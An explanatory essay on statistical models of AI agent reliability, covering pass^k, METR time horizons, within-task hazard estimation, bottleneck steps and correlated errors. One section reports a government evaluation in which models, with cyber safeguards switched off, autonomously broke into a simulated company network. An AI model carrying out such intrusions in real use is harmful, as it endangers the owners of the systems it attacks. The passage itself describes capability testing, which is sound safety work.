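In agent evaluation, pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed (this k is unrelated to the Weibull shape parameter). Unlike pass^k, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Yao and colleagues used pass^k in 2024 in τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that deal with users and operate software tools. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue that most benchmarks measure success on a single attempt, while companies that deploy agents need them to succeed consistently.

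The estimate of pass^2 from more than two runs is the share of pairs in which both runs succeeded. Four successes in six runs give 6 successful pairs out of 15, or 40%. If an agent had the same chance p of success on every task and its runs were independent, pass^k would equal p^k. Differences between tasks raise pass^k above p^k, so Tran-Truong and Le (2026) treat the gap as a sign of hidden heterogeneity.

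Models' success on groups of related questions is sometimes close to what independent errors would predict. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models got 96–98% of single answers right but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family of four closely related questions. At those accuracies, four independent answers would all be right 85–92% of the time. The best models' errors therefore seem to be scattered over many families instead of concentrated in a few that the models cannot do.

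### Unanimous runs in METR's data

Agents usually get the same result each time they repeat one of METR's tasks. Nguyen and Fithian counted how often an agent's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed. Some agreement is inevitable on tasks that are very easy or very hard for the agent. Six independent runs that each have a 95% chance of success all succeed 74% of the time, while six with a 50% chance all end the same way only 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian therefore calculated how much agreement to expect if runs were independent and an agent's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes humans. About 60% of the sets of runs should have been unanimous, but 83% were.

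The excess shows that the time a task takes humans leaves out much of what decides whether an agent succeeds. For example, one task can be harder for all agents than another of the same length. Nguyen and Fithian accounted for this with an item-response model, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. They also allowed for an agent's runs on the same task to be more alike than the task's difficulty and the agent's ability would imply, since those two numbers don't fully describe how well a particular agent does on a particular task.

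Six runs of one task therefore contain less information about an agent's time horizon than single runs of six tasks, so their model gives repeated runs less weight. An agent can also get the same result in each run without repeating the same actions. A reliability tracker at Princeton found that agents choose similar types of action from run to run but vary the order. It also found a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model, so many tasks still have mixed results.

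### Typical tasks and random tasks

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted another item-response model and expressed each task's difficulty as an equivalent length. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. For a task two standard deviations harder, the factor was about 22.

When difficulty varies this much, an 80% horizon can mean two things. Moss's "typical" horizon is the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of randomly chosen tasks. The marginal horizon is shorter because an unusually hard task lowers the success rate more than an unusually easy one can raise it. For example, an agent with an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty might have a 98%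 chance on an easier task and a 25% chance on one that is harder by the same amount, which averages to 68% across the three. At 50%, the gains and losses balance, so the two horizons are the same.

Moss estimated that the typical 80% horizon was roughly ten times as long as the marginal one, and the difference was larger for some models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal one was 0.8 minutes. METR's figure was 15 minutes, and Moss originally concluded that METR had overstated 80% horizons about tenfold by ignoring the variation between tasks.

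METR's staff replied in the comments that their curve already includes the variation in difficulty, because they fit it to the results of all tasks of each length, hard and easy. A wider spread therefore makes the curve shallower and lowers the 80% horizon. Moss accepted that it was wrong to call METR's figure a typical horizon, but doubted that the fitted curve captures the marginal horizon properly. A statistician who works with METR had built a model that averages over random tasks. Its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's, rather than ten times shorter.

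The two models probably disagree because they treat human times differently. METR has no valid human timing for 29% of its tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead. If an expert puts a four-hour task at one hour, it will look like an unusually hard one-hour task. Moss's model counts such errors as real differences in difficulty, whereas METR's statistician calculated horizons only from tasks that people had completed. Moss expects the gap to shrink in a model that allows for uncertain human times. Barry, in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), suggested raising the 80% horizons by about 20%, but could not rule out any increase from zero to 50%. The tenfold figure is therefore better read as a difference between two definitions than as the size of an error by METR.

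The choice of definition affects forecasts less than current horizons, because it shifts the trend without changing its slope. Assuming steady exponential growth, Moss forecast that agents would reach an 80% horizon of one month in February 2029 under the typical definition and in October 2030 under the marginal one.

### Why the success curve leaves the hazard open

In November 2026 Ruiqi Zhao worked out exactly how much a success curve reveals about the hazard within tasks. METR's log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 is a simple case. Suppose every task has a constant hazard λ, and hazards vary between tasks so that the density of each value is he^(−hλ), an exponential distribution with an average of 1/h. The average success rate on tasks of length t is then

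S(t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) × he^(−hλ) dλ = 1 / (1 + t/h)

This is METR's curve with a 50% horizon of h. If h is one hour, the average hazard is one per hour, with about 10% of tasks below 0.1 per hour and 5% above 3 per hour.

Any log-logistic curve with a slope below 1 can also be an average of constant hazards, with a more unequal mixture. A slope above 1 rules this out, because the curve's hazard rises before it falls, and averaging constant hazards can only produce a falling one. The published horizons can be used to tell which case applies, because the slope is at most 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. In METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 the ratio is a tenth, so hazards that are constant within tasks but differ between them can produce it.

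Zhao then allowed the hazard to change within a task. Each task has a multiplier Z for its difficulty, and an agent's chance of completing it is

P = exp(−Z(t/s)^k)

The parameter k describes how the hazard changes within one task, not the shape of the average curve. The hazard rises if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. The distribution of Z must be the same at every task length.

If a log-logistic curve has slope β, k must be at least β, because averaging over unequal tasks can only make a curve shallower. But k can be arbitrarily high if the tasks are unequal enough to flatten the average to that slope. A curve with a slope of 0.8, for example, could come from hazards that fall slightly, stay constant or rise steeply.

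The same reasoning applies to Hamilton's Weibull fits. A fitted k of 0.6 shows only that k within tasks is at least 0.6, so the hazard within tasks could be falling, constant or rising. When Zhao simulated an agent with a constant hazard in every task and varied the difficulty between tasks, the fitted k was 0.53. More data of the same kind would not settle which possibility is right, because even a perfectly measured curve is compatible with all three.

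### Estimating the hazard from pairs of runs

Repeated runs supply the missing information. If two runs of a task are independent, the probability that both succeed is the square of P:

P² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) t/s)^k)

The right-hand side is the chance of completing a task of the same difficulty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. Averaged over all tasks, pass^2 at length t therefore equals single-run success at length 2^(1/k) × t. If each unit on the axis is a doubling of human time, the pass^2 curve is the single-run curve shifted by 1/k.

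If the hazard is constant within each task, the shift is exactly one doubling of task length. In the example with hazards of 0.2 and 2 per hour, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 34% of the time, the same as one run of a two-hour task. If hazards rise within tasks, doubling the length lowers the success rate more than requiring a second success does, so the shift is less than one doubling. If hazards fall, the shift can exceed one doubling.

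The table applies this to an agent with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.8, whose single-run curve is the same in every row.

| Hazard within each task | k | Both runs succeed on one-hour tasks | Length at which both runs succeed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.8 | 33% | 25 minutes |
| Constant | 1 | 36% | 30 minutes |
| Rises | 2 | 43% | 42 minutes |
| Outcome fixed for each task | no limit | 50% | 60 minutes |

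Agreement between runs increases with k because a steeper curve within tasks needs greater differences between them to produce the same average.

Merlet Echavarría (2026) had already compared single and repeated runs in METR's data. Zhao reports that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time was on average 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in METR's first data release and 2.39 times shorter in the second. Merlet Echavarría presented this as a gap in reliability and did not study how the hazard changes. In Zhao's model the ratio is 4^(1/k), so a constant hazard (k = 1) would make it 4. The measured ratios correspond to a k of about 1.6. If all tasks of the same length were equally difficult and METR's curve had a slope of 1, the ratio would be 5.3. Requiring four successes therefore shortens the horizon less than it would if every run at a given task length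 had the same independent chance of success.

Zhao estimated 1/k separately for each model in both releases, which cover 170 and 228 tasks. The releases share 155 tasks and some runs, so the second is not an independent check on the first. No model's 95% confidence interval for 1/k was entirely above 1, which would have clearly indicated falling hazards. Zhao points out that this does not prove falling hazards are absent.

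Zhao defined frontier models as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. Many of the intervals for these models lay entirely below 1, which suggests rising hazards.

| Data used | Frontier models pointing to a rising hazard, first release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that people were timed on | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
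| Only tasks with estimated human times | – | 0 of 6 |

Runs that METR launched together might all fail because of the same fault in the computer system, which would look like a difference in task difficulty. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with pairs of runs from batches at least an hour apart. In the first release, this gave an estimate of 1/k for GPT-5 of 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54, almost the same as with all pairs.

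The second release gives weaker support because the result depends on where the human times came from. The median estimate over all eligible models was 0.66 for the full set of tasks, 0.78 for tasks with measured human times and 0.98 for tasks with estimated times. Zhao could not establish why. Pooling the two kinds of task can distort the shift if the proportion of each changes with length. Random errors in the human times are another possible cause, although they would usually raise the estimate of 1/k, hiding a rising hazard.

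Several other assumptions cannot be checked from the outcomes. Runs in different batches could still share a cause of failure, which would make hazards falsely appear to rise. For this to happen, the correlation between these runs would have to be strong in the first release, between 0.57 and 0.77 for the frontier models, but only between 0.26 and 0.65 in the second. The estimates could also be wrong if METR reran hard tasks more often at some lengths than at others. Zhao's test of whether the hazard rises or falls assumes that the average success curve is log-logistic, though it does not require the Weibull form.

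### Whether longer tasks are also harder per minute

Even if the estimates of k are right, concluding from them that the hazard rises during a task requires assuming that a longer task behaves like a shorter one continued. For example, the first hour of a two-hour task would have to be as risky as a complete one-hour task of the same relative difficulty. We can't test this with METR's data because each task appears at only one length.

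Without that assumption, a k above 1 means only that the agent's chance of failure grows faster with human time than it would under a constant hazard. The difficulty of tasks might grow faster than the time people need for them. A bug that takes a programmer eight hours may be obscure from the start, rather than a series of eight one-hour bugs. An agent could then be more likely to fail in the first minute of the long task than in the first minute of a short one, even if its hazard doesn't rise as it works.

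This alternative is plausible because human time is an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, for example, found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. But even without tasks under eight minutes, four of the five frontier models in the first release and nine of the ten in the second still had intervals below 1, so the short tasks alone do not explain Zhao's result.

If the hazard rises during a task, p^n overestimates success on long tasks when the step reliability p is measured on early steps. If longer tasks are harder from the outset, the multiplication rule may hold within each task, but with a lower p for longer tasks. Better memory or fresh starts might help an agent in the first case but do little in the second.

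Zhao proposes cutting a long task into nested versions, each ending at a later point, and running the agent repeatedly on every version. Inserting errors into some runs would help separate differences between tasks from the effects of the agent's own mistakes and its ability to recover from them.

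## Tasks that turn on one or a few hard steps

Suppose a task has 100 independent steps, and an agent is 99.9% reliable on 99 of them but only 50% reliable on the other. The agent gets all 99 easy steps right 91% of the time, so it completes the task about 45% of the time (0.91 × 0.5). The hard step is a bottleneck step because it largely determines whether the agent succeeds.

| Step reliabilities | Mean step accuracy | Task success |
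|---|---|---|
| 99 steps at 99.9%, one at 50% | 99.4% | 45% |
| 99 steps perfect, one at 50% | 99.5% | 50% |
| 99 steps at 99.9%, one at 90% | 99.8% | 82% |
| All 100 steps at 99.4% | 99.4% | 55% |
| 99 steps perfect, one impossible | 99.0% | 0% |

Making the 99 easy steps perfectly reliable adds five percentage points to task success, while raising the hard step's reliability to 90% adds 37. This is mainly because the hard step has more room to improve. An extra point of reliability on the hard step raises task success only about twice as much as one on an easy step, but no easy step can improve by more than a tenth of a point.

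Mean step accuracy does not show whether an agent has a bottleneck. It is 99.4% both for the agent with a bottleneck and for one that is equally reliable on every step, but the second agent's task success rate is ten percentage points higher. For a given mean, task success is highest when all steps are equally reliable.

As the agent improves, its task success rate stays at 91% of its reliability on the hard step. Task success therefore rises with scale as suddenly or as gradually as reliability on that step does. A single bottleneck does not explain why the agent learned that step quickly.

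Several hard steps can make success look sudden even when the agent masters them one at a time. If three steps each succeed 10% of the time and the rest always succeed, the agent completes the task 0.1% of the time. Mastering one hard step raises that rate to 1%, a second to 10%, and the third to 100%. Someone who tests the agent ten times at each stage will probably see no successes after the first improvement, about one after the second, and ten after the third.

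### The hardest subtask

An agent may fail at a hard step by chance or because it lacks a skill. A simple model of missing skills gives every subtask a difficulty and the agent an ability a. The agent can do every subtask whose difficulty is at most a, and no others. Let F(a) be the share of all subtasks within its reach. A task that draws n subtasks at random is then possible only if the hardest of them is within reach, so average success is

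S = F(a)^n

This is the multiplication rule with F in place of p, so one cannot tell missing skills from random slips by average success alone. On any one task, however, an agent that never slips goes from 0% to 100% success when its ability passes the difficulty of the hardest subtask. The average over many tasks rises smoothly because these jumps happen at different levels of ability.

How much ability a longer task requires depends on how common very hard subtasks are. Suppose the share beyond reach falls exponentially with ability, so that F(a) = 1 − e^(−a). Setting S to one half gives, for long tasks,

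a ≈ ln(n) + 0.37

Every doubling of task length then requires another 0.69 units of ability, so if an agent's ability rises steadily, its horizon grows exponentially. The difficulty of METR's tasks roughly follows this pattern, but random slips with an error rate of e^(−a) would produce it too, so the pattern does not favour missing skills over random slips as the explanation.

Retries can help distinguish the two explanations. If an agent solves half its tasks at the first attempt and its failures are independent slips, allowing three attempts raises its success rate to 88%. Retries don't help if it failed because half the tasks need a skill it lacks. Both causes can also be present. If a quarter of tasks need a missing skill and the agent has a two-thirds chance of solving each of the others on any attempt, it solves 50% of all tasks at the first attempt and 72% within three, but never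 more than 75%. The level at which success stops rising shows the share of tasks the agent can solve, provided a test or a person can recognise a correct result.

Missing skills would produce the many unanimous results in METR's repeated runs, but six runs are too few to distinguish an impossible step from a very unlikely one. An agent with a 2% chance of finding a necessary idea on each run has an 89% chance of failing all six.

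### O-ring theory and partial automation

Economists have long studied work in which one badly done task spoils the whole result. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat, and traces the idea to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer. Kremer called it O-ring theory, after the type of seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this theory, the value of the output depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together.

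Because the steps' success rates multiply, the steps are complements, meaning that doing one well raises the value of doing the others well. Improving one step's success rate from 50% to 90% adds 40 percentage points to task success if the other steps always succeed, but only four if they all succeed one time in ten. Kremer used this complementarity to explain why skilled workers tend to work together, and why small differences in skill can lead to large differences in output and pay.

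For the same reason, partial automation is most valuable when people do the hard step. If a person with 99% reliability takes over the hard step of the 100-step task, the success rate doubles from 45% to 90%, whereas taking over an easy step leaves it at 45%. The benefit requires knowing which step is hard, and it disappears once the agent can do that step as well as the person.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add in *O-Ring Automation* that automation frees time for the remaining work. Suppose a job has two tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day the worker spends on it. Splitting the day equally gives an output of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine does one task at a quality of 0.4, the worker can spend the whole day on the other, and output rises to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, even though the machine does its task worse than the worker did. Automating both tasks at that quality would give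 only 0.16.

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, automating one task therefore changes the return to automating the others. Automation may pay only if firms automate several tasks at once, so adoption can be abrupt even if machines improve smoothly. Workers' income can rise under partial automation because the remaining bottleneck tasks become more valuable. Measures that count the tasks in a job that AI could do will then overstate how many workers it displaces. In the 100-step example, the job would be counted as almost fully automated even though the result still depended on a person.

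Where the hard step falls in the sequence also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps in which AI can carry out unbroken runs, called chains. A hard step in the middle that a person has to do splits one chain into two. When AI becomes reliable enough at that step, the two chains join. This is one way a smooth improvement in AI can produce an uneven gain in productivity.

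### Where errors fall in practice

There is some evidence that a few decisions matter much more than the rest. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply to LeCun's argument by dividing a text's tokens into two kinds. Key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, depend on distant context or general knowledge. The others follow from grammar and the nearby words, and the model rarely gets them wrong. If k of the n tokens are key, the probability of a correct text is about

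(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for the two kinds. Arbuzov and colleagues draw on earlier measurements that put the share of key tokens at 5–10%.

Even if only a small share of tokens are key, the chance that a text is correct can still fall exponentially with its length. If 9% of tokens are key, each with a 1% error rate, and the others are always right, a text of 1,000 tokens is correct about 40% of the time and one of 10,000 tokens about 0.01% of the time. The decline is slower than exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. For example, if every tenfold increase in length adds ten key tokens, each with a 5% error rate, each such increase multiplies the chance of success by about 0.6.

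Arbuzov and colleagues propose this slower growth as a hypothesis. They support it with a system that compresses context by 99% and loses less than 1.5% of its accuracy. But showing that a text can be stored compactly doesn't show that only a few decisions have to be right. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates on the same benchmark. Their evidence concerns tokens, and they leave the link to agents' steps for later work.

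Wang and colleagues had a language model find the earliest fault that led to failure in each of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 88 of these runs, people had already marked a decisive step, one whose correction would have avoided the failure. The earliest fault in those 88 runs arose a median of 18% of the way through. It coincided with the decisive step in 40 runs and came before it in 37, usually because the plan already contained a wrong assumption that the decisive step acted on. Wang and colleagues also cite *Failure as a Process* (2026), an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later.

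Every failed run has a first error, so finding one does not establish a bottleneck. The timing of first errors is more informative. If serious errors occurred at a constant rate, runs would have to average about 3.7 of them for half the failed runs to have their first error in the opening 18%. About 90% of failed runs would then contain at least two serious errors, but Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault in only 34 of the 95.

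That pattern fits runs whose outcome depends on an early decision, but it has other possible explanations. An agent may continue long after its first error, as the one waiting for Alex Turner did, which makes the error look early relative to the whole run. The model that read the runs may also have missed later faults, and no human annotators checked its work. To show that a task has a bottleneck, researchers would need to collect many runs of it and find that most fail at the same step.

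### An abrupt change on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a sharp change between models. The institute, a government body, tests whether AI systems can break into simulated company networks without human help. Zero Energy is its hardest such network and the first without a deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, never completed it. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed it in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team defended the network.

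Small gains in reliability across many steps can explain progress on one of the AI Security Institute's earlier networks, where the attack takes 32 steps. The institute reports that, in ten runs each, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three times. If all the steps were equally hard and a run ended at its first failure, those averages would imply that the models succeed at each step 95.3% and 97.6% of the time. They would then finish the attack in 22% and 46% of runs. The actual results are compatible with those rates given so few runs, although both are on the low side, as they would be if the later steps were harder.

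Small gains in step reliability explain the Zero Energy result less easily. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation of the model's cyber abilities, found that average success on a set of multi-step scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. If all steps are equally reliable, the multiplication rule implies that the error rate per step fell by a factor of 2.5. Astra succeeded in all 11 of its Zero Energy runs, which implies, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 76%. With 2.5 times Astra's error rate per step, Sol should have succeeded about half the time or more, and the probability of even five failures in a row would have been at most about 3%.

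Sol may have lacked an ability that this particular network required. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its networks before. Nobody had planted a route through the network, so a model that could only apply known methods might have been unable to get through.

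The comparison with Irregular's scenarios is rough, however. An average over scenarios of unequal difficulty can hide a much larger improvement on some of them. Sol also belongs to a cheaper line of models than Astra, so the two are not successive versions of the same product. The institute notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. A limit on time or tokens can turn a gradual difference in speed into an abrupt difference in success. The two Astra models both succeeded every time but differed greatly in speed, with a median of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2.

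A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, although they still had no login credentials. This may have removed a bottleneck, since the models did not have to break into the network from outside. If both models had the same head start, the error cannot explain why Astra succeeded and Sol failed, but it remains unclear whether Astra could have completed the whole attack. Thesis9 says the institute's next version will have separate tests for starting outside the network and starting with access already inside it.

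Knowing where Sol's attempts ended would help decide between the explanations. If nearly all of them stopped at the same stage, that would suggest a bottleneck, and the institute could check by starting Sol just past that stage. Attempts that ended at many different stages would fit an accumulation of small errors better.

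## Error rates that change during a run

The probability that an agent gets through n steps without an error is

P(no error) = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₙ)

where λₜ is the hazard at step t, given no earlier error. This rule is exact. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, derive it from the definition of conditional probability. As with the product of milestone rates, the errors need not be independent. If the hazard is constant, the rule reduces to pⁿ.

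A change in the hazard during a run can greatly affect the chance of finishing without an error. An agent with a hazard of 1% per step for the first 50 steps and 3% for the next 50 completes 13% of runs without an error, compared with 37% if the hazard stays at 1% throughout.

Researchers often report step accuracy instead of the hazard. Step accuracy is the share of all runs in which the agent gets a given step right, including runs that already contain an error, so it can fall during a run even if the hazard does not change. Suppose an agent has a hazard of 1% at every step, but gets 20% of steps wrong after its first error. Over 100 steps, its step accuracy falls from 99% to 87%. It still completes 37% of runs without an error, the same share as an agent with the same hazard whose mistakes don't affect its later steps. Raising its average step accuracy of 92% to the power 100 would give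 an estimate of only about one flawless run in 4,000.

### Correlated errors

If an agent gets each of ten steps right in 90% of runs, and the errors are independent, it gets all ten right in 35% of runs. If the steps always succeed or fail together, it gets all ten right in 90% of runs. For fixed step accuracies, this kind of positive correlation makes a flawless run more likely. In the second case, the hazard (the chance of an error at a step when all earlier steps were right) is 10% at the first step and zero afterwards.

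The chance that two steps both succeed is the product of their accuracies plus the covariance of their outcomes. For longer tasks, Esary, Proschan and Walkup proved in 1967 that the chance of succeeding at every step is at least the product of the accuracies if the outcomes are "associated", a strong form of positive dependence. Positive correlation between every pair of steps does not guarantee this. For example, three steps could each succeed 40% of the time, and each pair 20% of the time (more than the 16% expected from independence), without all three ever succeeding together.

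A rising hazard instead lowers the chance of a flawless run. People confuse it with correlated errors because when an agent keeps making mistakes after its first one, its errors are correlated and its step accuracy falls. The agent that waited 81 turns for a reply from the wrong colleague made strongly correlated errors, but only the first could affect whether the run was flawless.

### The argument in *Beyond pass@1*

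Khanal and colleagues argue that positively correlated errors make failure on long tasks exponentially more likely than independent errors would. They start from the correct observation that correlation increases the variance of the number of errors in a run. If each of T steps has error rate ε and each pair of errors has covariance c, they conclude that

P(all succeed) ≤ exp(−εT − cT(T−1)/2)

The ten steps that succeed or fail together are a counterexample. In that case ε is 0.1 and c is 0.09, so the formula limits the probability of success to at most 0.6%, but the true probability is 90%. The argument fails because a higher variance with the same average number of errors can mean that more runs have many errors and more runs have none. Khanal and colleagues also recommend that developers prioritize reducing the correlation over reducing the error rate. But where a single error ruins the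 task, reducing the correlation without improving step accuracy would generally make success less likely.

A long task could still be harder than the multiplication rule predicts for other reasons, so this section examines their data separately. They ran ten open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. They grouped the tasks by how many minutes they would take a person: up to 5 (short), 5 to 30 (medium), 30 to 120 (long) and over 120 (very long). To predict success under a constant error rate, they treated a medium task as two short ones and a long task as four. They compared two of the models with these predictions, and both succeeded less often than predicted. The table shows the same calculation for all ten.

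| Model | Short | Medium: predicted | Medium: observed | Long: predicted | Long: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 86% | 93% | 74% | 85% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 88% | 96% | 78% | 79% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 94% | 88% | 94% | 78% | 82% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 95% | 90% | 90% | 81% | 79% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81% | 65% | 60% | 43% | 44% |
| Mistral 24B | 74% | 54% | 53% | 30% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 56% | 44% | 31% | 37% |
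| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 57% | 48% | 33% | 22% |
| Mistral Nemo | 54% | 29% | 12% | 8% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 6% | 9% | 0.4% | 2% |

On medium tasks, six of the ten models did worse than predicted, one of them by a fraction of a point. On long tasks, eight did better than predicted, although several differences are within the margin of error of up to ten percentage points. Average success stopped falling after that, with 50.5% on long tasks and 52.1% on very long ones. We would expect tasks of unequal difficulty to produce a steep early fall that levels off, so this pattern gives little support to the claim that reliability decays faster than exponentially.

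The time a person takes on a task was also a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. Khanal and colleagues note that some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight agent actions. They cite early failures as further evidence of correlation. GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing the first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on very long ones. But failures that early suggest the very long tasks were harder from the start.

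### Puzzles that need more moves

Guo and colleagues found that success rates fell faster than exponentially as puzzles required more steps. They asked models to rearrange a list into a target order by swapping neighbouring items, writing out the list after every swap. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10. If the hazard were constant, it would have solved 47% (0.78³) at depth 30 and 29% (0.78⁵) at depth 50.

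To explain the shortfall, Guo and colleagues let the hazard rise in a straight line:

λₜ = a + bt

If the hazard, meaning the chance of an error at step k given no earlier errors, is a + bk and stays small, the chance of a flawless run of n steps is about exp(−an − bn²/2). A fit to 5,000 puzzles gives a = 2% and b = 0.1 percentage points per step, so the hazard is 3% at step 10 and 7% at step 50.

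| Depth | Constant hazard | Rising hazard | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 77% | 78% |
| 30 | 47% | 34% | 34% |
| 50 | 29% | 10% | below 10% for deeper puzzles |

With these values the 50% horizon is about 22 steps, compared with 35 if the hazard had stayed at 2%. A rising hazard also reduces the benefit of lowering the error rate. Under a constant hazard, halving the error rate doubles the horizon, but here halving the hazard at every step lengthens it only from 22 steps to 36. When most of the hazard comes from the rising part, the horizon grows with the square root of the reduction in hazard, so a tenfold longer horizon would need a hundredfold reduction.

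Differences in difficulty between puzzles of the same depth would make the fall shallower, but deeper puzzles may also be harder at every step, which would make it steeper. Any two orderings of eight items are at most 28 swaps apart, so puzzles at depth 30 need longer lists, which give the model more to copy correctly after each swap. Guo and colleagues also capped answers at 8,192 tokens and acknowledge that the cap may explain part of the fall on the deepest puzzles. The hazard within a single run could therefore rise more slowly than their fit suggests, or not at all.

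Guo and colleagues attribute the rise in errors to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. As the text gets longer, attention spreads over more of it. They estimate that the spread they measured accounts for about 11% of the rise, and they attribute the rest to a process they did not measure.

They also argue that training cannot remove the limit. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 worked solutions, its accuracy on puzzles deeper than 20 rose by only 0.9 percentage points. A result from one small model is weak evidence that the limit applies to all models, and training on chains of problems greatly helped the similarly small model in *R-Horizon*.

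Without tools, the twelve models they tested had 50% horizons of 19 to 31 steps, including 27 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 29 for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. When GPT-4o could call a program that solves the puzzle, it succeeded on 82% of puzzles deeper than 50. An agent that can write and run code could avoid much of this problem by having a program keep track of the list.

### Repeating one simple operation

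*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used tasks that repeat one operation, so the steps should not get harder as the task gets longer. In the simplest task, the model replaces each letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. In the others, it adds two long numbers or multiplies strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. The study tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, all without tools.

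The researchers plotted 19 curves of success against length, each for one model on one version of a task. All 19 fell faster than they would with a constant error rate, which shows that errors per symbol increase with length. The length at which success fell to 50% ranged from 7 to 344 symbols. Several formulas with a rising error rate fitted about equally well, so the exact form of the increase can't be determined from these data.

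Splitting a task into parts tests whether the error rate is constant. If it is, doing the task in two halves doesn't help, because p^(n/2) × p^(n/2) is still pⁿ. When Hou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro multiply the quantum strings in two parts and then join the results, the length at which it succeeded half the time rose from about 80 symbols to 136, and with three parts it rose to 155. The model must have made fewer errors per symbol when it had less to do at once.

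These results do not show where in a string the extra errors occur. A model might become less accurate as it works through the string, or it might be less accurate on a long string from the first letter, for example because it skips steps in its reasoning. Each prompt also contained ten problems, so the total work grew ten times as fast as the length of one string. Hou and colleagues infer that errors at different positions influence each other, and they base a model borrowed from physics on that idea. However, independent errors would produce the same curves if their rate depended on the length of the task.

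*LongProc* (2025), a benchmark in which models write out long procedures, shows a similar pattern in older models. They generally made more errors per entry in longer outputs, although a constant error rate fitted Gemini 1.5 Pro's results on two tasks.

### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues studied what happens within individual runs. To measure how well a model carries out a plan, separately from whether it can devise one, they supplied the plan and the knowledge it required. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the researchers name one word, and the model must look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total.

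All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. This implies an average hazard of at least 4.5% per turn. If the hazard had stayed at 1%, 86% of runs would still have been flawless. The task itself could explain part of the difference. The total starts at zero, so the first turn requires no real addition, and later totals can have more digits.

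Step accuracy also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues considered two causes. The growing text might make the task harder whatever it contains, or the model might become less accurate after seeing its own mistakes, an effect called self-conditioning. To separate the two causes, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

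Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than on the first turn even when every earlier answer was correct, which is evidence for the first cause. Accuracy dropped further as the researchers inserted more errors, which is evidence for self-conditioning. Scale mostly removed the first effect but not the second. Non-thinking models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning results from training models to predict likely text, since the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

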